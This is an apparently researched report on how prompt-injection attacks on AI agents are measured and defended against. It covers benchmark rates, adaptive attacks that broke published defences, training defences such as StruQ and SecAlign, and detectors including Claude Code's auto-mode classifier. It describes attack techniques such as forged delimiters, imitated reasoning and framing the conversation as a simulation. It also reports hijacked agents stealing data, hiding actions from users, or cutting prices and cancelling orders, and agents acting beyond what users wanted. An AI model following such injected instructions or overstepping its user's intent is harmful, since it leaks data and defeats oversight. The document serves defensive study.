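Secondary sources disagree about what the Opus 4.5 figures measured. VentureBeat attributed them to coding environments and to Shade, an automated attack tool made by the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) rules this out, because Shade's attacks on the model in coding succeeded only 0.3% to 0.7% of the time at one attempt. The figures for one, ten and a hundred attempts come from a different Gray Swan product, the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, which tests agents that use tools. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes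 the figures to a Gray Swan benchmark, and VentureBeat's article elsewhere gives 4.7% as the model's ART score.

The launch chart's figures could come from either of two ART charts in the card. One covers indirect injection alone, and the other adds direct injection and jailbreaks. The launch chart's title refers to "prompt-injection style attacks", which fits both. If the figures come from the combined chart, the rate for indirect injection alone was lower, because including the direct attacks raised every model's rate.

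Gray Swan took the benchmark's attacks from an arena where thousands of experts had competed to break models, and kept those that worked on several models, so 4.7% is not the chance that an ordinary malicious email works. Willison commented that one attempt in twenty still succeeded, and advised developers to keep assuming that a motivated attacker will get through.

Small tests need similar caution. On tasks where the model operates a computer's screen, Shade never succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning, even with 200 attempts per scenario. The other per-scenario rates Anthropic gives for this test are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that the test had only 14 scenarios. Even if these were a random sample of what users do, zero out of 14 would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with almost one scenario in five being vulnerable.

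### AgentDojo and the hijacking test of January 2025

Many published rates come from AgentDojo, an open-source test framework that researchers at ETH Zurich introduced in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, travel, the messaging service Slack and banking, each with its own tools. The tester gives the agent a legitimate user task and plants instructions for a second task, the injection task, in data the agent reads along the way. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the injection task. Because the framework and its standard attacks are public, different groups can run the same test, but developers can also tailor a defence to those particular attacks.

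In January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the national standards institute NIST, reported on its *Technical Blog* on tests that went beyond the standard attacks. It tested an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best performers on AgentDojo. The staff fixed errors in the scenarios and added more serious injection tasks, such as running a program from an untrusted address or sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger.

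They then worked with testers from the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of user tasks from the workspace setting and scored them on other tasks from the same setting, so an attack that worked only on the tasks used to develop it would score poorly. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings without adaptation.

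CAISI looked more closely at five injection tasks, for which the average success rate was 57%, though rates varied widely between tasks. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to mailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and sending a ransom demand. Stealing the user's data had a low success rate but severe consequences. Running a malicious script was both likely to succeed and severe, because an attacker who can run code on the user's computer can launch other attacks. An average doesn't account for these differences in severity. An HR department would likewise want a separate rate for the loss of a staff record.

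When CAISI made 25 attempts at each task, the average attack success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had had the same 57% chance of success, independently of the others, the average would have reached almost 100%, so at least one task must have remained much harder than the others.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is several generations old, so the 81% is no guide to current models. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its models scored so well on most public benchmarks that the results no longer distinguished one model from the next, so it stopped reporting ART. But the model that CAISI tested had also done well against existing attacks, and it did worse against new ones written for it.

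### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of test on 12 published defences. The developers of most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The group, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose the attack it thought most likely to work against each defence.

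All of the attacks follow a loop: propose some hostile texts, score how close each comes to the goal, select the best and use them to update the next round. The four families differ in how they do this:

- Gradient-based attacks calculate from the model's internals which changes to the text would make the desired output more probable.
- Reinforcement learning trains another language model to write attacks by rewarding the ones that come closer to success.
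- Search-based attacks keep a collection of texts, have a language model vary the most promising ones, and repeat.
- Human attackers write a text, look at what the system does and revise it.

More than 500 people took part in the human attacks through an online competition. Gradient-based attacks need full access to the model and were still unreliable, so the group recommends the other three types. Search and human attacks can work with only the system's visible output, although search is faster if the attacker can also see a detector's confidence score.

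Ten of the defences address prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Automated attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Adds markers that separate trusted from untrusted text | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on example attacks | Reinforcement learning | Succeeded in every case tested |
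| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example attacks | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate classifier screens the text | Search | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | A separate classifier screens the text | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret word | Reinforcement learning | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | Search | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

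The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are defences against jailbreaks, and they fell to reinforcement learning in 98% and 100% of cases.

The contrast with static tests is sharpest for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Against AgentDojo's standard attacks, the success rate with these defences was as low as 1%. MetaSecAlign had a reported rate of 2% on the same framework. Each defence stopped the benchmark's attacks but almost none of those designed to defeat it. The successful attacks often looked ordinary. Some presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted, so repeating the user's request, as Prompt Sandwiching does, didn't help. Others imitated messages from the system's operator. It is hard for a classifier to flag such attacks without also blocking a lot of legitimate mail.

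On a subset of the scenarios, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants between them broke every scenario. The comparison favours the humans, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of several hundred people succeeded. But they had limited information about the system and limited feedback from it.

In these percentages, an automated search counts as successful if it eventually produces a text that works, so a rate of 95% doesn't mean that 95 out of 100 malicious emails get through. The group tested different defences on different tasks and warns against using these rates to rank them. It also checked the successes by hand, because an attack can fool a model that grades the results as well as the model under test. Many other tests rely on such graders. Anthropic, for example, used a smaller Claude model to grade its browser test, and expected the grader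 to report some false successes but miss almost no real ones.

All 12 defences are also in-band, so the study gives no evidence about out-of-band defences such as the mail tool's rule on staff records. For in-band defences, it shows that a low attack success rate in a static test can't support a claim of robustness. A good result against an adaptive attacker doesn't prove robustness either, since a stronger attack may appear later. Nasr and colleagues accept this and ask developers to try as hard as they can to break their own defences before publishing.

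Few developers had been doing so. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 attack papers, 14 of which used automated optimisation, but tests of defences still relied mainly on hand-written templates.

### Attacks that come from another model

Many recent tests fall between static and adaptive. The testers take attacks that were adapted to one model and use them unchanged on another. These transferred attacks may miss weaknesses that only the second model has.

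Anthropic's tests of coding agents have moved in this direction. It described the attacker used on Opus 4.5 as having 200 attempts to refine its attack. The attacker used on Opus 5 had trained on the same 40 scenarios, but against a previous set of models. The card reports the results under adaptive attackers, but the 0.56% success rate against Opus 5 came from an attacker that had not trained against that model. The rate for Opus 4.8 was 7.03%. If the attacker had trained against Opus 4.8, some of the improvement may come from its not having trained against Opus 5. Anthropic used to report a live competition in which people attacked the newest model directly, but the one for Opus 5 was still in preparation when the card came out.

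In a large public competition, attacks that had worked on robust models often worked on weaker ones, but attacks that had worked on weaker models did not transfer to robust ones in the same way. Gray Swan invited people to attack 13 leading models in scenarios involving tools, code and computer use, and more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts. They broke every model at least once, though this is a fairly low bar at an average of about 19,000 attempts per model. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed the results with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the US and British government institutes, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* summarises them.

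An attacker trained on older, weaker models therefore has to transfer its attacks in the harder direction, so a test that uses one probably understates what someone could achieve by practising on the new model. Transfer also affects comparisons between companies' models. ART and its replacement, the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, both consist of attacks that transferred well between models. Anthropic warns that one Google model's score on the newer benchmark isn't comparable with the others because participants attacked that model directly when the benchmark's attacks were collected.

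### Fewer attempts and less knowledge

A company whose product fails an adaptive test can reply that real attackers are less patient and less informed than researchers. Anthropic makes this argument in the Opus 5 card. Its tests let the attacker optimise against the test scenarios and try many times, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent, and each further attempt increases the risk of detection. Both points apply to the stranger who writes to the HR department.

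Not knowing how a defence works hinders an attacker less than it might seem. The search attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time without this knowledge, and full knowledge raised the rate only to 95%. CAISI's attacks also worked in settings they weren't written for. An attacker can also practise on their own account, which gives them most of what the researchers had in the test, except the customer's configuration.

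The number of attempts makes more difference, as the Opus 4.5 figures show, but how much it matters depends on whom the attacker is targeting. VentureBeat contrasts phishing campaigns, which reach millions of people once each, with a state that tries thousands of variations on a single target. A criminal who emails 10,000 companies with similar assistants once each could expect 56 successes if the 0.56% rate for coding carried over to email. For this kind of attack, the rate per attempt is the relevant one. A rival or stalker who wants one employee's record will keep trying, so the rate per scenario matters.

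The defenders' strongest argument is that attacks can take a lot of time and computing power. Nasr and colleagues left this out because they wanted to know whether a defence can be broken at all, and they don't count a day's work on a cluster of processors as real protection. That standard makes sense for a defence that guards something valuable, particularly as one person can find an attack text that works and sell it to others. But the operator of a website that tricks agents into buying a $3 licence is unlikely to spend days on each new model. Nasr and colleagues also think detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

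Adaptive tests are better at showing what a determined attacker could do than at predicting how many incidents a company will have. A buyer needs to know how many attempts the testers allowed, how many scenarios had a successful attack, and whether the attackers had practised on the model being sold. Vendors often don't publish this. In a mid-2026 comparison of four developers, VentureBeat found that only Anthropic had reported how success rates rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 gave a single score against known attacks, and Google's documents for Gemini 3 gave no injection results.

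## Marking untrusted text and training models to disregard its instructions

The simplest way to defend the HR department's assistant is in-band, by telling the model which text came from outside. A developer can do this in the prompt within minutes. A company that trains models can go further with another in-band defence, teaching them to treat such text differently.

### Delimiters and spotlighting

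A delimiter is a marker that the software places before and after the untrusted text. The system prompt tells the model to summarise everything between the markers and not to follow any instructions there. An attacker who guesses the closing marker can write it into the email and continue with what looks like a new request from the user. Choosing a random marker for each request prevents this, but the model may still follow an instruction between intact markers.

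Microsoft researchers developed the idea further in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024). Besides delimiters, they tried two methods that change the whole text. Datamarking replaces every space with a rare character, so that "the office closes at noon" reaches the model as "the^office^closes^at^noon", and the prompt explains that text written this way is data. Because the mark runs through the whole passage, the attacker has no single boundary to forge. The other method encodes the text in Base64, a string of letters and digits that looks nothing like a user's request. Only the most capable models of the time could decode it while reading without making the summary worse.

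Spotlighting reduced attack success from over 50% to below 2% on the GPT models of 2024. Those attacks were fixed in advance. Nasr and colleagues later used an attack that adapted to spotlighting and got past it in more than 95% of cases. Spotlighting still protects against crude injections and takes little effort to add.

Forged boundaries are still a common technique. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts the attempts in Gray Swan's public competition by method. About 56,600 used fake delimiters or similar syntax to make one part of the input appear to end and another begin. These succeeded 4.0% of the time, compared with 3.2% for all attempts. Most attempts combined several methods, so the difference may not come from the delimiters alone.

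### Ranking instructions by source

How much a marker affects a model's behavior depends on how the model was trained. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training a model to rank instructions by source. The developer's system prompt comes first, then the user's messages, then the results of tool calls. The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only if it is compatible with the higher ones. For example, a user may ask for a summary in Spanish but may not cancel the developer's rule against discussing salaries.

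The training data covered both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible ones, the researchers split a request into parts, placed the parts at different ranks and trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For conflicting ones, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction. They treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as conflicting, which makes the training data easy to produce but doesn't account for a user who wants the assistant to do what a colleague's email asks.

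The training made GPT-3.5 Turbo more resistant even to some kinds of attack that the training had not included. The model also refused some harmless requests that it should have accepted.

OpenAI now uses the term "instruction hierarchy" mainly for tests in which a user tries to override the developer, and its recent models rarely fail these. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks by OpenAI's automated attacker. It failed on 3.77% of indirect attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. One likely reason for the gap is that users seldom have grounds to contradict the developer's rules, while agents constantly have to use tool results to decide what to do next.

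### StruQ's reserved separators

Ordinary delimiters are weak because an attacker can type them. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) instead introduces the instruction, the data and the response with reserved tokens that only the application can produce. A filter deletes these tokens from the data before it reaches the model, so an attacker gains nothing by writing them in an email.

The filter is ordinary software and works regardless of what the model does. The model still has to learn what the separators mean, and that part of the defence is in-band. The researchers therefore trained it on both normal examples and examples with an extra instruction in the data. When there was an extra instruction, the correct answer was always the answer to the original one.

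In tests on models of 7 billion parameters, hand-written attacks almost never worked, but attacks that used the model's gradients succeeded about half the time. These attacks search for ordinary tokens that have a similar effect to a forged separator, so they don't need to forge one. Ye and colleagues found that models identify a speaker largely by style, which may explain why such tokens exist.

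### SecAlign's preference training

StruQ shows the model only the right answer. *SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, also shows it the wrong one and trains it to prefer the first to the second. It uses a standard method called direct preference optimisation, which minimises this loss for each training pair:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

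For the HR assistant, one pair could look like this:

- $x$ is the complete input: the request to summarise the new mail, then the messages, with the stranger's paragraph among them.
- $y_w$ is the preferred output, a summary of the messages.
- $y_l$ is the rejected output, a tool call that fetches the employee's record.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with its current weights $\theta$, generates $y$ from $x$.
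- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model from before this training.
- $\beta$ is a constant that controls how far the model has to move away from the frozen copy to achieve a low loss. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller move is enough.
- $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)\approx 0.69$. Suppose training makes the summary twice as probable and the tool call a thousand times less probable. With $\beta=0.1$, the expression in the brackets is $0.1\times(0.69+6.91)=0.76$, and the loss falls to 0.38. Training on correct answers alone would have rewarded only the increase in the summary's probability.

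Building the pairs requires no human judges. The researchers took two examples from a public set of instructions and answers, and inserted the instruction from one into the data of the other. The set already contained both answers, so the answer to the original instruction became $y_w$ and the answer to the inserted instruction became $y_l$. The original pairs contain written answers instead of tool calls, but the loss applies to tool calls in the same way because they are also text.

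SecAlign takes the preferred answer in each training pair from an example without an injection, so the model learns to respond as though the inserted text were absent. This may explain why SecAlign made Llama leave such text out of its answers more often in the tests by Hermon and colleagues. For an HR assistant, a better preferred answer would be a summary that mentions the inserted request but doesn't act on it.

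The researchers originally reported that attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time, even when they were more sophisticated than those in training. Nasr and colleagues later reached a 96% success rate against a larger version with 70 billion parameters, which Meta had released. That version also took part in the Gray Swan competition. Dziemian and colleagues assembled a set of successful attacks, with at most nine per model and scenario. The set included 217 against SecAlign and 44 against Claude Opus 4.5, although SecAlign faced fewer scenarios because it can't process images.

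### Training against an attacker that improves

StruQ and SecAlign prepare a model for attacks that people wrote or assembled beforehand. In adversarial training, another program looks for attacks that work on the model, and the model trains on what it finds. The ideal version of this would solve

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(u,d)}\Big[\max_{a\in A}\,\ell(\theta;\,u,\,d\oplus a)\Big]$$

Here $u$ is the user's request, $d$ is the data, and $d\oplus a$ is the data with the attacker's text $a$ inserted. The set $A$ contains everything the attacker could write, and the loss $\ell$ is high if the model follows $a$. The goal is to find weights that do well against the worst text for each task. Nobody can calculate that maximum, because $A$ includes every text that fits into an email. Developers instead train against the best attacks they can find, so the model's resistance depends on the attacker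 used in training.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's tests in which automated attackers repeatedly revised their text to make Gemini disclose a user's private information through a tool call. Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on these attacks to answer the user's real request instead. The new models resisted attacks better than Gemini 2.0 and did ordinary tasks about as well, but adaptive attacks could still succeed. The researchers also found that a more capable model isn't automatically harder to hijack.

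In the Gray Swan competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate of all 13 models, at 8.5%. It did worst when operating a computer's screen, where 16.2% of attempts succeeded, compared with 8.9% when it called tools. Gemini 3 Pro, from Google's next generation, was more resistant. Of the set of attacks that Dziemian and colleagues had collected, 16% worked against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

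OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a language model that learns to attack other models by playing against them. In each scenario, the attacker controls one part of the environment, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page. OpenAI rewards it for causing a valid failure, and rewards the defending models when they resist *and* complete the user's task. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new methods. OpenAI used as much computing power for this training as for some of its largest post-training runs, then used the finished attacker to generate injections for GPT-5.6's training.

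To test whether GPT-Red's attacks generalized, OpenAI rebuilt scenarios from the Gray Swan competition, which GPT-Red had not seen in training. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human participants. In another test, GPT-Red developed an attack on a simulation of an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then used it on the real agent. The agent lowered the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelled another customer's order.

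The training also made models more resistant to known attacks. One family of direct injections, which imitates the model's own reasoning, had success rates reaching 95% or more against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers who use this method will still succeed fairly often.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a further gain, with the failure rate on indirect attacks by GPT-Red falling from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra. But Astra was trained using the same approach and the same kind of attacker, so this test favours it, and attacks written by people are a better check.

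### What the public competition measured

The Gray Swan competition had 41 scenarios and a prize fund of $40,000. In one scenario, an assistant checks a user's mailbox for urgent messages. The attacker controls part of a marketing email and has to make the assistant mark a notice about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

An attack usually counted as successful only if software confirmed that the agent had carried out the harmful action and a language model judged that the agent's final answer hid this from the user. By this standard, 8,648 of 271,588 attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them.

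These rates are lower than the rates of harm because an attack must also be hidden to count. Gemini carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its final answer met the conditions in only about half of those cases. The HR department would want to know both rates, because even if the assistant admits sending a record to a stranger, the user can report the leak but can't get the record back.

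In other respects the competition favoured the attacker. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Gray Swan also had companies' filters switched off where possible, to test the models alone. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn.

That bound doesn't cover attackers who can write again after seeing a reply. In jailbreak tests of GPT-5.2 that VentureBeat describes, the success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attacker could continue the conversation, but that result may not carry over to prompt injection.

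Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant relation between a model's score on difficult science questions and its resistance to prompt injection. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the questions, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. The companies' training methods seem to matter more than general ability, so buyers can't assume that a smarter model will be safer.

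### The Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark

Gray Swan later turned this work into the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark with the British and American government institutes and several model developers. The benchmark uses 28 new scenarios in coding, computer use and tool use. Every attack is meant to cause harm that is hard to undo, such as stolen data, deleted files or unwanted payments. Participants found the attacks, and the organisers selected 1,130 that worked on many models.

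Anthropic ran the benchmark on its own and other companies' models in July 2026 and reported how likely an attacker was to succeed at least once within 15 attempts:

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
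| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. One attempt against Sol was therefore more likely to succeed than 15 attempts against Opus 5.

Anthropic sells the models at the top of this table, so an independent run would be more convincing. It tested its own models without additional safeguards, but it tested the others through their public interfaces, which may include some. Any such safeguards would have made the competitors look better, so this difference doesn't explain Anthropic's lead. A more serious concern is that attacks in the benchmark may resemble ones that a company has already trained against. The benchmark's scenarios are new, but after the first competition, Gray Swan gave the participating companies the successful attacks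 on their own models.

The benchmark's attacks, about 40 per scenario, are also fixed. They don't change in response to the model, so "15 attempts" doesn't mean that anyone revised an attack after it failed.

With only 28 scenarios, small differences mean little. If the 2.0% is an average over scenarios, it could come from a single scenario where the attacker succeeds slightly more than half the time, with no successful attacks in the other 27. The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 amounts to less than a fifth of one scenario, but the gap between Anthropic's models and the rest is too large to dismiss on these grounds.

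OpenAI published newer figures in September. On a larger set of 1,810 attacks from the first months of 2026, an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts in 8.5% of cases against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol scored 20.0% in Anthropic's run, so the two versions of the test are not interchangeable, and Astra's 8.5% cannot be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0%. OpenAI also tested Astra with safeguards on, so its result includes more than the effect of training.

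Astra's two results also show how much the attack success rate depends on who wrote the attacks. For 8.5% of attacks on the Gray Swan set to succeed within 15 attempts, the average attempt must succeed roughly 0.6% of the time or more. That is about three times the 0.21% for GPT-Red, the kind of attacker Astra had trained against, but the scenarios also differ.

### Why a low rate is not a guarantee

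A model's resistance can change sharply from one test to another. On the IPI benchmark, Luna was the weakest of the three GPT-5.6 models and Sol the strongest. On OpenAI's own indirect attacks, the order was reversed, with failure rates of 2.94% for Luna, 3.32% for Terra and 3.77% for Sol.

Anthropic's models show an even larger difference. Mythos 5 did better than Sonnet 5 on the IPI benchmark, but worse when Anthropic tested both without safeguards on 129 simulated browsing tasks. The tests used attacks from professional testers and allowed ten attempts per task. Attacks succeeded in 71 tasks against Mythos 5 and in nine against Sonnet 5.

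Letting a model reason before it acts doesn't reliably help either. In Anthropic's coding tests, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 17.44% of the time without extended reasoning and 7.03% with it. On the browsing tasks, the success rate against the same model rose from 17.8% without reasoning to 31.5% with it. In the public competition, the most successful method was to forge a passage of the model's own reasoning, though most of the models there had reasoning switched off.

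Rates also depend on which attacks are known at the time, so a single discovery can change them. One participant in the competition wrote a text that presented the conversation as a simulation with a control panel. With minor changes, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, all of which would have scored better in a test run before the text existed. Because it worked on models from several companies, Dziemian and colleagues suspect a weakness in how developers generally train models to follow instructions.

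Training can't rule out such discoveries, because it lowers the average loss on attacks in the training data, and an attacker needs only one that isn't there. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports the IPI results and comments that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, though developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. The benchmark supports the claim of progress on specific cases but can't establish whether general prevention is impossible.

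The choice of model still matters for the HR department. On the IPI benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts was about 22 times as likely to succeed against Luna as against Opus 5. But if the attack in the stranger's email succeeds, the more resistant model has the same access to the staff records as the weaker one.

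## Detecting injected instructions and suspicious actions

Even the most resistant model sometimes follows an injected instruction, so developers add detectors to look for signs of an attack. For example, a detector can examine a stranger's email before an HR department's assistant reads it, the assistant's internal state while it reads, or the tool call the assistant generates afterwards. Every detector produces both false positives (alarms about something harmless) and false negatives (attacks that raise no alarm). Lowering the alarm threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text, so judging a detector requires both error rates.

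### Classifiers on incoming text

Meta's PromptGuard 2 is a small language model, with 86 million parameters, that scores text for explicit injection techniques, such as telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions, giving it a new role or imitating special formatting. If the score is above a threshold, the surrounding software can drop the text before the agent reads it. The first version was also meant to detect subtler attempts to change an agent's goal, but it had no information about what the user wanted and flagged too much harmless text, so Meta narrowed its task (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, *LlamaFirewall*, 2025).

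On a private set of English jailbreak prompts, PromptGuard 2 caught 97.5% of attacks at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts. It did worse on indirect injections. When Meta's researchers replayed recorded AgentDojo runs of ten models under one standard attack, the classifier reduced the attack success rate from 17.6% to 7.5% with little change in utility. It therefore missed more than two-fifths of the injections that had worked. The adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues got past PromptGuard in more than 90% of cases.

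The harm from a false positive depends on what the software does after an alarm. If it drops the text, the HR officer may never hear about a genuine email. Google's Chrome browser has an agent that works on web pages. A classifier checks each page while the agent's main model processes it, and an alarm prevents the agent from acting on that content. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) concedes that this classifier "cannot flag everything" but does not report its error rates.

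### Probes on a model's activations

A text classifier judges the wording of an email, while an activation probe examines how the model has processed it. Each layer of a language model converts every token into a list of numbers, called activations. To build the simplest kind of probe, a developer collects the activations $h$ for texts with and without injected instructions. The developer then finds weights $w$ and a constant $b$ for which the score

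$$s=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

is close to 1 for texts with an injection and close to 0 for the rest. The function $\sigma$ is the same one as in SecAlign's loss. The probe needs little extra computing power because the model calculates $h$ anyway. By the time it produces a score, the model has read the email, but the software can still stop the tool call that follows.

Ye and colleagues' classifiers work in much the same way, but they were built to study role confusion, not to raise alarms. Attention Tracker, a published detector, uses a related signal. It measures how strongly the model attends to the user's request as it begins its answer. An injected instruction tends to pull attention away from the request, so the detector raises an alarm when the request receives too little.

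Attention Tracker achieved an AUC of 1.00 on standard benchmarks. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. But Narisetty and colleagues cite tests on another dataset in which the detector missed 69% of attacks. An attacker who changed only the separator tokens in the injected text got past it every time.

A high AUC can also hide poor performance at the threshold a company would use. On Meta's English set, PromptGuard 1 had a slightly higher AUC than its successor (0.987 against 0.98), but it caught only 21.2% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. AUC covers every threshold, including ones that would flag half the mailbox, so a buyer should ask for the detection rate at a tolerable false positive rate.

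An activation probe requires access to a model's internals, so an HR department that uses a closed model has to rely on the vendor. A new model generally needs a newly trained probe. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs a probe on tool results and adds a warning to suspicious text instead of removing it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives no error rates and doesn't say whether the probe reads activations.

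### Classifiers on proposed actions

Anthropic publishes more about the other detector in Claude Code's auto mode, which judges tool calls so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. By November 2026, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A tool call passes through these steps:

1. The software allows reading, searching and edits inside the project folder without consulting the classifier. Users can also allow other specific actions in advance.
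2. For any other call, a language model gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If the verdict is to block, the model looks at the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
4. A blocked call goes back to the agent with the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to do the task.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the tool results so that injected text can't reach the classifier, and removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't influence its decision. For the HR assistant, such a classifier would receive a request to summarise new mail, followed by a call that sends a staff record to an outside address, a mismatch that is obvious even without the stranger's email.

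A drawback of this design is that the classifier can't determine where a detail in a tool call came from. If the user had asked the assistant to answer routine requests for documents, the stranger's address would look like any other recipient's. Text the user pastes in still reaches the classifier as part of the user's message.

Chrome's User Alignment Critic follows the same principle. It receives a description of the proposed action but not the unfiltered page content, and vetoes the action if it doesn't serve the user's goal. Parker gives no error rates for it either.

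Meta took the opposite approach with AlignmentCheck, an experimental detector that also reads the agent's reasoning. In Meta's own test of 300 harmless and 300 malicious scenarios, it caught over 80% of attacks with fewer than 4% false positives. Reasoning can show that an agent's goal has changed, but it can also expose the detector to the attacker's arguments. Anthropic's classifier did worse on a set of real dangerous actions when its input included the agent's messages and the tool results.

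The error rates for auto mode vary widely with the test. Anthropic published its first results alongside the design and added more in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), including results on attacks that the safety organisation Apollo Research inserted into recorded coding sessions. Ji, Li and colleagues independently tested auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), using requests that left it unclear how far the agent could go. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports the detailed figures from that test.

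| Test data | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic's staff | 0.4% | – |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | – | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | – | 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands planted in a study | – | 11% |
| Apollo's synthetic attacks, after improvements | – | 7% |
| 253 actions on Ji and colleagues' ambiguous requests | 19.8% | 81.0% |

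None of these rows measures how often the classifier stops an agent hijacked by prompt injection. The synthetic attempts to send data out most resemble the theft of a staff record. The 52 real actions came from an agent that was too eager to help. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. With only 52 real actions, the true rate behind the 17% could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

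Ji and colleagues chose requests that a classifier was likely to misjudge, so their 81% miss rate doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures. Many of the misses were file edits that never reached the classifier. Among the 160 actions that did, it still missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

Anthropic also commissioned a test with actual injections, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. But without auto mode, the average success rate against those models was only 0.09%, so the test had almost no successful attacks for the detectors to stop.

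### Ten attacks in a million documents

Even a detector with good error rates can produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose a company's agents read one million documents, ten of them malicious, and a detector catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless documents. On average it catches 9.5 attacks and raises about 10,000 false alarms. The probability that an alarm is real is therefore

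$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.95\times 10}{0.95\times 10+0.01\times 999{,}990}\approx 0.1\%$$

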